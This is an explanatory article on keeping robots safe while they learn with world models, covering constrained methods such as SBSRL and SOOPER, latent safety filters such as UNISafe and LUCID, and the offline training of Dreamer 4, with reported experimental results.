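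In the real-world test, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. Its controller chose 60 actions per second. The safety measure was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a fast crash counted for much more than a light touch. The limit on this measure was 15, which allowed minor contact.

SBSRL first trained on 25,000 real transitions collected by a safe but mediocre policy, then learned online for 75 episodes. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. The car earned more reward than the original policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that averaged the cost estimates of its five networks, instead of requiring each estimate to be within the limit, had higher costs during training.

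This version of SBSRL uses neural networks, and Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems don't apply to it. It enforces the limits with an augmented Lagrangian, the method that failed to keep ActSafe safe. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since SBSRL applies a separate limit for each network and starts with better data. But they suggest that the log barrier isn't essential.

In simulation, the researchers ran SBSRL 25 times on each of five tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a quadruped. It met the limit in every episode of online learning. Like ActSafe's, this result excludes the collection of the initial data, which could have been done by an unsafe policy.

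### Handing over to a safe policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeps its first safe policy throughout training and returns to it when necessary. This *prior policy* can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may be slow as long as it is safe.

While a new policy controls the robot, SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost. Before each action, it checks whether

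cost so far + Q(s, a) < d

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and the prior policy then takes over. (The full formula also discounts later costs.) Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has used 4 of it. If Q is 5, the total is 9 and the new policy may act. If the car speeds up and Q rises to 7, the total is 11, so the prior policy acts instead. SOOPER's check resembles a safety filter, but it also shapes what the new policy learns.

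An imagined rollout ends where the prior policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 6 and the new policy could earn 9 by staying clear of the tyres, it learns to stay clear. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with no multiplier or barrier. Without these early endings, costs remained high on the two tasks tested, because the policy received no signal during imagined training that it was triggering the handover.

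SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, so it expands its safe set while learning the task instead of in a separate exploration stage. The paper proves that, with high probability, the limit holds in every episode. It also proves that the average reward lost per episode through not yet knowing the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. ActSafe's theorem doesn't cover reward during expansion, when the robot in the example earns 4 points instead of 6.

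The proof requires that, from *every* state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit. This is a strong requirement because it covers states that the prior policy would never enter on its own, such as driving at full speed a metre from the tyres. A policy that is safe only because it drives slowly may fail to brake hard in such a state.

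On five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with prior policies trained under slightly wrong physics. It met the limit on all five and did at least as well on each as the other methods that met the limit. It also learned a cart-pole task from camera images, although an existing agent had already trained the image encoder.

The researchers then tested SOOPER with the same kind of car and tyre course as in the SBSRL test. On average over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy from a simulator and kept the measured cost within the limit. The results were similar in another experiment, where the prior policy learned from 25,000 recorded transitions, or about ten minutes of driving. But the policy that drove the car to collect those transitions had also come from the simulator.

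These substitutes are much better than 200,000 unprotected steps, but they need a simulator or a controller that is already good enough to keep the robot safe, which is easy to arrange for a car on a small course. The tests also don't show whether the methods work with a Dreamer-type model on a real robot, since both cars got their position from a motion-capture system and used small networks that predict positions and speeds, not images. Both methods also assume that the robot returns to a starting position after every episode, and Vignola and colleagues note that such manual resets are difficult in practice.

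## Checking each action before it is carried out

In a *safety filter*, the *task policy* proposes each action, a monitor checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it, and a *backup policy* takes over if it could not. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, the filter can stop an unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

### One step with the robot and the vase

Suppose the robot drives straight at the vase at 1 metre per second and makes ten decisions per second, so it covers 10 cm per step. Each braking step takes away a quarter of its full speed. It therefore rolls another 7.5, 5 and 2.5 cm before it stands still, 15 cm in all. (The numbers are invented, and the robot can't steer.)

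1. At 30 cm from the vase, the task policy proposes full speed. This would leave the robot 20 cm away, where it could still stop with 5 cm to spare. The filter lets the action through.
2. At 20 cm, the task policy proposes full speed again. This would leave the robot 10 cm away, with the vase still intact, but stopping takes 15 cm. The filter refuses the action.
3. The backup policy brakes. If it stays in control, the robot stops 5 cm from the vase.

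A monitor that looked only for collisions in the next step would have allowed the second action.

Two earlier methods build such a monitor. *Shielding* computes it before learning starts, from a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The agent then follows the rule as long as the simplified model is right. Wang and colleagues list shielding as a defence at the stage where an agent acts. *Recovery RL* learns the monitor instead, by training a critic on recorded violations to estimate the risk of each action. When the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead.

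### Finding the point of no return in a latent space

Unlike the distance to a vase, the point at which sweets are about to spill from an open bag is very hard to express as a formula. But people can easily see in a photograph that the sweets *have* spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such labelled images to build a filter inside a world model. They adapt Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. The method normally needs equations of motion, which they replace with imagined rollouts.

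First, a classifier ℓ learns to give a negative number to latent states that show a failure and a positive number to the others. A value function V then extends this judgement to the future:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

- ℓ(z) is the classifier's output for the present latent state z.
- z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and E averages over the possible predictions.
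- maxₐ picks the action with the best future, so V assumes that the robot does its utmost to stay safe from now on.
- min keeps the worse of the present and the future, so a later recovery can't cancel out a failure.

In the vase example, ℓ can be the distance to the vase in centimetres, with negative numbers for a collision. At 20 cm and full speed, braking stops the robot 5 cm from the vase, so V = min(20, 5) = 5. At 10 cm and full speed, ℓ is still 10, but V = min(10, −5) = −5 because the robot will hit the vase even if it brakes.

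Unlike SafeDreamer's cost critic, V depends on the worst moment under the safest possible behaviour, so it doesn't change with the task or with who proposes the actions. The same filter can therefore check actions from a Dreamer actor or from a person using a hand controller.

The filter lets an action through if V of the predicted next state is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise it uses the backup policy, an actor that learns together with V. Both learn by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations, with the world model frozen. To make this learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor γ:

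V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

A later version of the filter raises γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training, so that V learns first about imminent failures and then about those further in the future.

### How many failures the filter prevented

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with a fixed speed, for which they could compute the exact answer. They used 250 starting points from which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle. The backup policy, which used camera images and the car's heading, avoided it from 240 of them. A policy trained on the car's true position avoided it from 246.

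In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling. In one recorded run, V turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, a filter whose critic estimates the risk of failure, with two risk thresholds. Each row below covers 50 attempts.

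| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented nearly half of the failures without stopping the agent from working. This reduction in risk is useful but far from a guarantee of safety, because one attempt in five still failed.

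In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model was DINO-WM, a transformer that predicts image features, rather than a Dreamer model. A deliberately poor task policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A good task policy worked as well with the filter as without it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags in new colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. The image features probably carried over to the new bags while the predicted motion did not.

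### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A filter trained on imagined rollouts shares the world model's errors. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data from a car that never entered a certain failure zone, then had the model imagine the car driving in. In the predicted images, the car jumped out of the zone to a safe place. A value function trained on such rollouts would rate driving into the zone as safe.

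Their filter, UNISafe, counts high epistemic uncertainty as a failure in its own right. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and the uncertainty u measures how far their predictions differ beyond the noise that each network itself expects. UNISafe replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the state shows a known failure *or* if u exceeds the threshold ε. The value function then also marks the states from which the robot can't avoid ending up somewhere unfamiliar.

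The threshold ε comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a limit from held-out data. In one simulated task, ε was set so that, with 95 per cent probability, at least 95 per cent of the steps in a new, familiar kind of run stay below it. This limits false alarms but does not bound how many dangerous steps the filter misses.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe with a DreamerV3 agent that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 simulated starts, the agent failed in 41 per cent of attempts without a filter, 30 per cent with the plain latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. Compared with the plain filter, UNISafe intervened about five times as often and left 8 per cent of attempts unfinished rather than 1 per cent.

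Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements on a real robot arm, each of which had brought down a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the plain filter, but in only 8 per cent with UNISafe. This is the largest improvement in this group of studies. However, the blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement, and they say the model can't reliably protect a tower whose blocks start in an entirely different arrangement.

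If even the backup action has an uncertain outcome, UNISafe can halt and request human help. It did so when the camera image looked very different from the training data. Halting is more suitable for a robot arm beside a tower than for a car on a motorway.

### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between networks can stay low while their predictions are wrong, as Khan and Šiljak found with a slippery floor. Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* that a filter can fail as a result. They added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed there, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold by comparing the value function with that function's training target, also reacted too late, because both quantities came from the same wrong model.

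Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly. After each action, they take the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent distances set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

While the predictions match the images, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. When the car starts to slide, q grows and V̄ falls, so the backup policy takes over earlier. A cap on q keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't correspond to any real situation.

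In one of their simulations, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The plain filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, but the adaptive filter intervened in time. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate.

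The paper also reports 480 runs in which a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were delayed, the paper's filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters.

The filter reacts to errors that have already happened, so it acts too late if the first slide on a wet floor causes an accident.

A different problem lies in the E of the value equation. If an egg usually slides off a spatula the right way up but sometimes flips over, the average outcome may look safe. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the model's average prediction with its worst plausible one:

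V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ min_f E[V(z′)] }

Here f ranges over altered versions of the model's prediction that stay close to the original and lead to familiar latent states. A second network learns to find the worst of them while the backup policy learns to withstand it.

The researchers tested this filter, LUCID, on an arm that had to slide one block onto another. The block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and these changes were hidden from the arm. A DreamerV3 task policy failed in 54 per cent of runs without a filter, 54 per cent with the plain latent filter and 19 per cent with LUCID. LUCID also raised its success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the imagined states be familiar, the arm never completed the task, because the second network could generate an impossible accident for any action. On a real arm serving fried eggs,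 LUCID cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

### Learning what failure looks like

All these filters need data on the failures they are meant to prevent. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 spills, and Seo and colleagues recorded 90 failed attempts at the Jenga task.

An experiment by Seo and colleagues shows how much such data matters. They trained filters for the simulated car on 1,000 careful runs plus a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in failure. They then measured how well each filter told safe states from unsafe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.50:

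| Random runs added | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Uncertainty can therefore replace most of the missing examples, at least in a task this simple. LUCID has no substitute for them, because its search for the worst case can't produce an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. Spilled sweets are easy to stage for a camera, but examples of injuries would have to come from simulators, dummies or near misses.

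### Refusing too much

A filter can always miss fewer dangers by refusing more actions, but then the robot may not finish its job. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* also builds a filter on each of its three latent states, aiming to accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous actions. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze with a block in it, and the backup policy brakes.

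| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% |
| The world model's latent state | 30% | 39% |
| The same, trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 32% |
| A separate latent state trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% |

The first two latent states do not separate safe movements from dangerous ones, so filters that use them have to block both. With the separate latent state, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended against a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent. Perhaps a safety filter for Dreamer should therefore have its own encoder instead of sharing the actor's latent state, although the evidence comes from one maze and a different type of world model.

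Safety filters that switch abruptly to the safest possible action interrupt the task more than necessary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) corrects the proposed action smoothly instead, and reports twice the task-completion rate of switching filters. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids the need to train a new value function for each new rule by letting users specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running.

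The check also has to be fast. Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others they tested but within the arm's limit of 67 milliseconds. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), one version takes more than four times its limit of 50 milliseconds, and the simulator pauses until it finishes. The robot in the vase example would travel over 20 cm in that time, more than the 15 cm it needs to stop. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) runs the filter for a real Unitree G1 humanoid on an external graphics card.

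### Filters while the agent is still learning

A filter could in principle protect a Dreamer agent during data collection, when its policy is at its worst, but the four main studies don't test this. Nakamura and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, Cao and Bansal, and Seo and Bajcsy all trained their filters on fixed world models and used them to check actions from people, recordings or policies that had finished learning. In the block-lifting test, most of the filter's training data came from the unfiltered Dreamer agent, so the filter wasn't in place during the riskiest period.

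Using a filter from the start could also slow learning. UNISafe steers the robot away from the unfamiliar situations that ActSafe would seek out. In the example with the wet tiles, it might block the harmless loop, so the robot would keep taking the detour. Missing data can make a filter too cautious even without an uncertainty term. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that had only driven straight or turned left, the filter marked as unsafe every state in which the car had to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

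Seo and colleagues suggest widening the model's coverage by using the measured uncertainty as a reward for safe exploration, but they leave this to future work. Until then, people could collect the missing data under supervision and retrain the filter.

The task policy also has to learn what to do after an intervention. In Cao and Bansal's simulation, some runs went unfinished because the backup policy had pulled the arm back to safety and the task policy had never learned to continue from there. SOOPER partly avoids this problem because its new policy learns not to trigger the handover.

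## Training without any interaction: Dreamer 4

Training only on recordings would avoid the unprotected period in which the agent gathers its own data. Hafner and colleagues took this approach with Dreamer 4, published in September 2025. One of their reasons is that letting a partly trained policy control a physical robot is often unsafe. They also point out that online interaction requires someone to reset the scene and provide rewards in real time.

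Dreamer 4 drops the collecting steps from the training loop. The remaining steps happen once, in three phases:

1. **Pretraining.** A *tokenizer* learns to compress video frames, and a *dynamics model* learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the actions.
2. **Agent finetuning.** The dynamics model gains a reward predictor and a policy, which imitates the people in the recordings.
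3. **Imagination training.** The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

The world model has 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as DreamerV3's default model. The tokenizer accounts for 400 million of them.

### Compressing the video

In the main experiment, each recorded frame is 640 by 360 pixels, or about 691,000 colour values. The tokenizer compresses a frame to 8,192 numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the image. During training, between 0 and 90 per cent of a frame's patches are hidden from the tokenizer. Hafner and colleagues found that this made the dynamics model's videos more spatially consistent.

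The compressed frame replaces *z*, the random part of the latent state in earlier Dreamers. The dynamics model is a transformer that uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, instead of a recurrent memory *h*. If a robot with such a model turned away from the vase for longer than that, the model would have to predict the vase's position without any frame that showed it.

### Four passes per frame

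The dynamics model generates each frame by removing noise, like the diffusion models described earlier. To train it, Hafner and colleagues mix recorded frames with noise:

x_τ = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · frame

"Frame" here means the tokenizer's 8,192 numbers. The *signal level* τ is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a clean frame. The network receives the noisy frame, the earlier frames and the actions, and predicts the clean frame. Generating a new frame takes four passes through the network:

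1. Starting from pure noise, the network predicts the clean frame. The noisy frame moves a quarter of the way towards this prediction.
2. The network makes a new prediction from the less noisy frame, which moves a third of the remaining distance.
3. After another prediction, it moves half of the remaining distance.
4. It moves all the way to the last prediction.

Typical diffusion models need 64 or more passes because their predictions are reliable only over small steps. Dreamer 4 needs only four because it uses a method called *shortcut forcing*, which gives the network the step size as an additional input. The network learns the smallest steps from recorded frames, and it learns to make each larger step match the result of two steps of half the size.

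"Forcing" refers to the noise on the earlier frames. During training, every frame in a sequence has its own noise level, so the network learns to predict from noisy earlier frames. During video generation, Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the frames the network has already produced, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in them. DreamerV3 has no comparable method for making its dynamics predictor less sensitive to its own errors.

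The choice of what to predict also limits drift. Many models of this type predict the difference between the frame and the noise, so their output has to contain fine, random-looking detail. Small errors in that detail can build up over a long video. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame itself. For the smallest steps, its loss is

L = (0.9τ + 0.1) · ‖predicted frame − recorded frame‖²

The loss weight grows as the noise decreases, because a network given almost pure noise can do little better than predict an average frame.

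Hafner and colleagues added these techniques one after another. They trained each version for 48 hours, generated 1,024 videos of about 20 seconds each, and measured the statistical distance between these and recorded videos. A lower distance is better.

| Version | Distance from real video | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 64 passes | 306 | 0.8 |
| Four passes | 875 | 9.1 |
| Four passes with shortcuts | 329 | 9.1 |
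| Predicting clean frames, with the loss on clean frames | 151 | 9.1 |
| More weight on less noisy frames | 102 | 9.1 |
| Complete model | 57 | 21.4 |

Shortcuts recovered nearly all the quality lost by using fewer passes, and the training loss on clean frames then more than halved the distance. The last row also includes a more efficient transformer and more numbers per frame. A good score means the videos look realistic overall, but they can still show the wrong consequence of an action.

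### Learning to imitate

In the second phase, the transformer receives extra inputs called *agent tokens*, which contain the current task, such as mining iron ore. Small networks use these tokens to predict actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead. The policy learns by *behaviour cloning*, meaning training raises the probability of the recorded player's actions.

The agent tokens can use information from the rest of the transformer, but not the other way around. Otherwise the world model could base its predictions on the task. Sequences chosen for the task "mine a diamond" tend to contain a diamond, so the model might predict a diamond just because the task was to mine one. With the one-way connection, the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

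The recordings also mark events, such as a player picking up a log. Hafner and colleagues used these marks to define 20 tasks, each with a reward only for success.

### Practising in imagination

For the third phase, Hafner and colleagues freeze the transformer and add a critic. Rollouts start from recorded situations. The world model generates the frames, the policy chooses the actions, and the critic trains on lambda-returns as in DreamerV3. The actor uses a different loss, called PMPO:

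L_actor = 0.5 · (average of ln π(a | s) where A < 0) − 0.5 · (average of ln π(a | s) where A ≥ 0) + 0.3 · (average of KL[π ‖ π_prior])

Here A is the advantage, and the loss uses only its sign. The first term makes actions with a negative advantage less likely, and the second makes all other actions more likely.

The two separate averages give rare cases more weight. If 9,000 imagined states have a positive advantage and 1,000 a negative one, each negative state counts nine times as much as each positive one. An accident therefore has more influence in a batch where most outcomes are good.

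### Staying close to the recordings

The third term of the loss penalizes the policy for moving away from π_prior, a frozen copy of the imitation policy from the second phase. KL is the same divergence used in the world model's losses, here applied to actions. The penalty discourages the policy from taking actions that people rarely took, for which the world model has little data.

Suppose a robot learns from recordings in which people drove it by one of two routes. The penalty for changing how often it takes the first route is as follows (the frequencies are invented):

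| People took it | The policy takes it | KL | Penalty (0.3 × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.83 |
| 50% | never | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The penalty is small when the policy gives up a common habit for an alternative that people also used, but large when it adopts something people almost never did. This asymmetry comes from the direction of the divergence, which Hafner and colleagues chose to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. If π and π_prior were swapped, completely giving up a habit would carry an infinite penalty.

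The penalty also works well with the sign-based loss. If the model wrongly predicts an enormous reward for some trick, the size of the error doesn't by itself strengthen the pull towards the trick, so it can't outweigh the penalty. However, an error that makes the trick look good every time still pulls the policy towards it at every update. The prior also reflects only as much care as the people in the recordings took, and it is a guess in situations they never met.

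In the second phase, half of the training sequences are drawn at random from the whole dataset, and half are chosen because a player accomplished one of the tasks. Behaviour cloning uses only the successful sequences. As a second precaution, the dynamics loss uses only the random ones, because a model trained on successes would make optimistic predictions. For example, if 1 in 100 recorded tunnels led to a diamond, but half the tunnels in the training set were chosen because they did, the model would learn to expect a diamond in about every second tunnel.

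### The offline diamond challenge

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 on a new version of the Minecraft diamond task, in which the agent is not allowed to play the game before the evaluation. They used 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded for VPT, OpenAI's earlier Minecraft project, and held back a tenth for evaluation. The full dataset is almost twice the 1,400 hours of online play that the paper lists for DreamerV3.

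The agent gets only the screen image and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It even has to craft tools by moving items around in the game's menus, which DreamerV3 could do with single commands. Each agent played 1,000 episodes of an hour, each in a new random world and with an empty inventory. The percentages below are success rates:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
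|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, offline version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model, pretrained with far more data and computation than Dreamer 4. Starting from the world model still produced a better imitator than starting from Gemma 3, so learning to predict the game seems to have provided knowledge more useful for playing it.

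As the last two rows show, practice in imagination made no clear difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The policy improved on what it had learned by imitating people, without any new experience of the game. This is good evidence that the model's predictions were accurate enough to learn from.

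The diamond result rests on much less evidence, because 0.7 per cent means seven episodes. If Dreamer 4 and the imitation agent were equally good, Dreamer 4 would get all seven diamonds in about one of 128 such comparisons, so the difference is probably real, but the rate is uncertain. Of the 290 episodes with an iron pickaxe, about 2 per cent ended with a diamond. The search for diamonds is long, and a memory of 9.6 seconds may help little.

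The agent also didn't plan the steps to the diamond itself. During the evaluation, it received a fixed list of 25 tasks, starting with mining ten logs and crafting twenty planks and ending with mining diamonds. Without these task prompts, the imitation agent that started from the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 16.9 per cent with them. VPT had no such prompts and never made a stone pickaxe, but the imitation agent made one in 38.4 per cent of episodes even without them.

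According to Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as VPT, which they say used 270,000 hours of web video. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) lists 70,000 hours for VPT, which would mean Dreamer 4 used about a thirtieth as much.

### Playing inside the model

A policy can practise usefully in a world model only if the model reacts correctly to actions that differ from the recorded ones. To check this, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several Minecraft world models with a mouse and keyboard. The 16 tasks included building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4, five in the large version of Oasis, and none in Lucid.

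After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate a large structure that the player had not built. An agent practising in such a model could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a house.

Inventory items in Dreamer 4 were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, though this was six times as long as that of the other models. The test shows that the model handles many ordinary actions, but it wasn't designed to measure how often the model misses a danger. That would require comparing imagined and real accidents.

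### Video without recorded actions

Most video doesn't record which commands produced the movements in it. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained several models on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the keyboard and mouse actions for only part of it. They measured how well the models predicted the next 16 frames, on a scale from 0 for a model with no recorded actions to 100 for one with all of them. The model given 10 hours of actions scored 53 on one measure of image similarity and 75 on another. The model given 100 hours scored 85 and 100.

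What the model learned about the effects of actions also carried over to new surroundings. One model was given actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and had to predict their effects in the Nether and the End, which look completely different. It scored 76 and 80. It still needed video of the Nether and the End, since a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether poorly.

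This could help with safety, because plenty of video shows things breaking and falling, but very little of it includes robot commands. A model might learn what a falling vase looks like from such video, and what the robot's motors do from a much smaller set of careful recordings. The experiment supports only part of this idea, since 16 frames last less than a second and the researchers didn't train agents in the models trained on fewer actions.

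### Why offline training doesn't make the agent safe

Dreamer 4 avoids accidents during training, but it has no cost predictor, cost critic or cost limit. Its rewards are for completing tasks and don't include DreamerV3's small penalty for lost health. When the agent dies in imagination, it loses only the reward it would have earned later. Hafner and colleagues report which items the agent obtained and how quickly, but not how often it died.

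The method would probably be compatible with a cost limit. Subtracting a cost penalty from the return would turn some positive advantages negative, and a larger penalty would turn more. But the loss uses only the sign of each advantage, so it would still treat an action that causes a scratch the same as one that causes an injury once both advantages were negative.

People also have to make the recordings, and 2,541 hours is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The contractors who played Minecraft could die in the game without consequences, so their recordings probably contain many dangers. People operating a real robot would try to avoid accidents, and a world model trained on careful recordings may never learn to predict one.

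After training offline, the policy still has to act in the real environment for the first time. Dreamer 4 failed to make an iron pickaxe in 71 per cent of its episodes, which is harmless in a game. A robot that was equally unreliable could cause accidents when first deployed, and a purely offline agent wouldn't learn from them. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data in future.

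The quality of both the reward predictor and the dynamics model matters. Timor splits the gap between imagined and real return into an error from each, and derives the best way to divide a data budget between the two. Reward data are usually more expensive than dynamics data, for instance when experts have to judge a robot's performance. Minecraft's event log provided reward data for free, but real settings such as kitchens have no such log.

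Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on 180 hours of video from real robot arms. A person could then steer the imagined arm to pick up objects or flip a bowl, and the predicted physics looked accurate. They didn't train a policy in this model or use it to control a real arm. Some of the recordings came from a reinforcement-learning policy acting on the real robots, so even this dataset depended partly on online interaction.

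### Replications and extensions

Several groups have since rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4. According to *OpenDreamer* (2026), a blog article by the software company Noqta, a team backed by the firm Reactor released an open reproduction of the world model in July 2026. It generates Minecraft in real time and also predicts clean frames. The code for imitation and imagination training was still to come.

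*Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all three phases, but on a simple simulated task of catching a ball in a cup. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* applies the world model to continuous control, and its developers describe it as an incomplete reproduction. None of the three repeats the diamond result.

The most informative follow-up is *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), which examines errors in a smaller model trained with the Dreamer 4 recipe. The model had 350 million parameters, was trained on recordings of 200 simulated tasks, and made errors at every stage. Given an unfamiliar maze, the tokenizer put the robot and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model's predictions sometimes did not reflect the action at all. In long rollouts, impossible events occurred, such as a ball jumping back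 into play after a point in Pong.

All these errors were most common where there was little recorded data. Because a few long tasks made up much of the data, Hansen and Wang trained the model further, drawing equally from every task instead of every frame. Predictions improved on average. Giving rare situations more weight helps the model learn what happens in them. This is compatible with Dreamer 4's rule of sampling the dynamics data uniformly, which addresses a different bias. That rule avoids selecting recordings by their outcome, which would distort how often things appear to go well.

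Hansen and Wang also looked for warning signs that need no labels. For one of these, they decoded a predicted latent state into an image, encoded the image again, and measured how much the state had changed. A large change suggests that the prediction doesn't correspond to anything the tokenizer has learned to represent. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, this measure and two others correlated strongly (about 0.8) with poor predictions. The sequences came from the training tasks, so it isn't clear that the measures would also detect changed physics, such as Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

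Hansen and Wang compared ways of collecting 50 additional recordings for each of ten new tasks. A planner then used each retrained model to choose actions. Random actions without a model scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Additional recordings | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| No movement | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Seeking situations that the model predicts badly | 0.33 |
| People playing | 0.36 |
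| Expert policy | 0.36 |
| All of them together | 0.39 |

Recordings of people playing were at least as useful as those from an agent that sought out the model's errors. This suggests that developers can adapt a model to a new task without running a partly trained policy in the situations the model predicts least well. Adding data from random actions, which many Dreamer agents start with, was worse than adding none. The scores are low, though, and each is an average over only three episodes per task.

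Other recent Minecraft agents have gone back to learning by interacting with the game. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* combines a planner trained on about 3,000 hours of video with a second model that turns the planned video into keyboard and mouse actions. The second model needs 140 hours of online interaction, a tenth of what DreamerV3 used.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported that four general-purpose AI agents had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote programs to control the players and received text instead of images, so the result isn't comparable with the offline challenge. Their success depended on being able to fail. They died 605 times, about once every eleven minutes of play for each agent, and recorded rules for the team after some of their losses.

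Hafner now heads Embo, a company that plans to apply a similar sequence of phases to humanoid robots. According to Embo (2026), the robots' model will learn first from internet video, then from the experience of the company's own humanoids, and finally by reinforcement learning, with practice in imagined scenarios. Embo hasn't said whether people or partly trained policies will control the real robots that collect data for the second phase.

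## Recorded data and learned simulators for physical robots

If a robot learns only from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, accidents can still happen while people make the recordings. They can also happen when the trained policy first controls the real machine, because it may not behave as it did in imagination.

### When the policy leaves the recordings

Suppose people steer the robot slowly round the vase for a few hours, and an agent learns from the recordings. While training on the world model's predictions, the agent learns that driving faster earns more points. The real robot then reaches the corner at a speed that no recording contains, so the world model's prediction of how far it would slide was unreliable.

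*Distribution shift* is the mismatch between the situations in the training data and the ones the learned policy encounters. It tends to grow over time because a slightly unusual action leads to a slightly unusual state, where the model predicts a little less accurately and the policy has even less data to rely on.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOPO* that offline training collects no new data to correct the model's errors. A policy can therefore exploit an error throughout training, and it first runs in the real environment at deployment.

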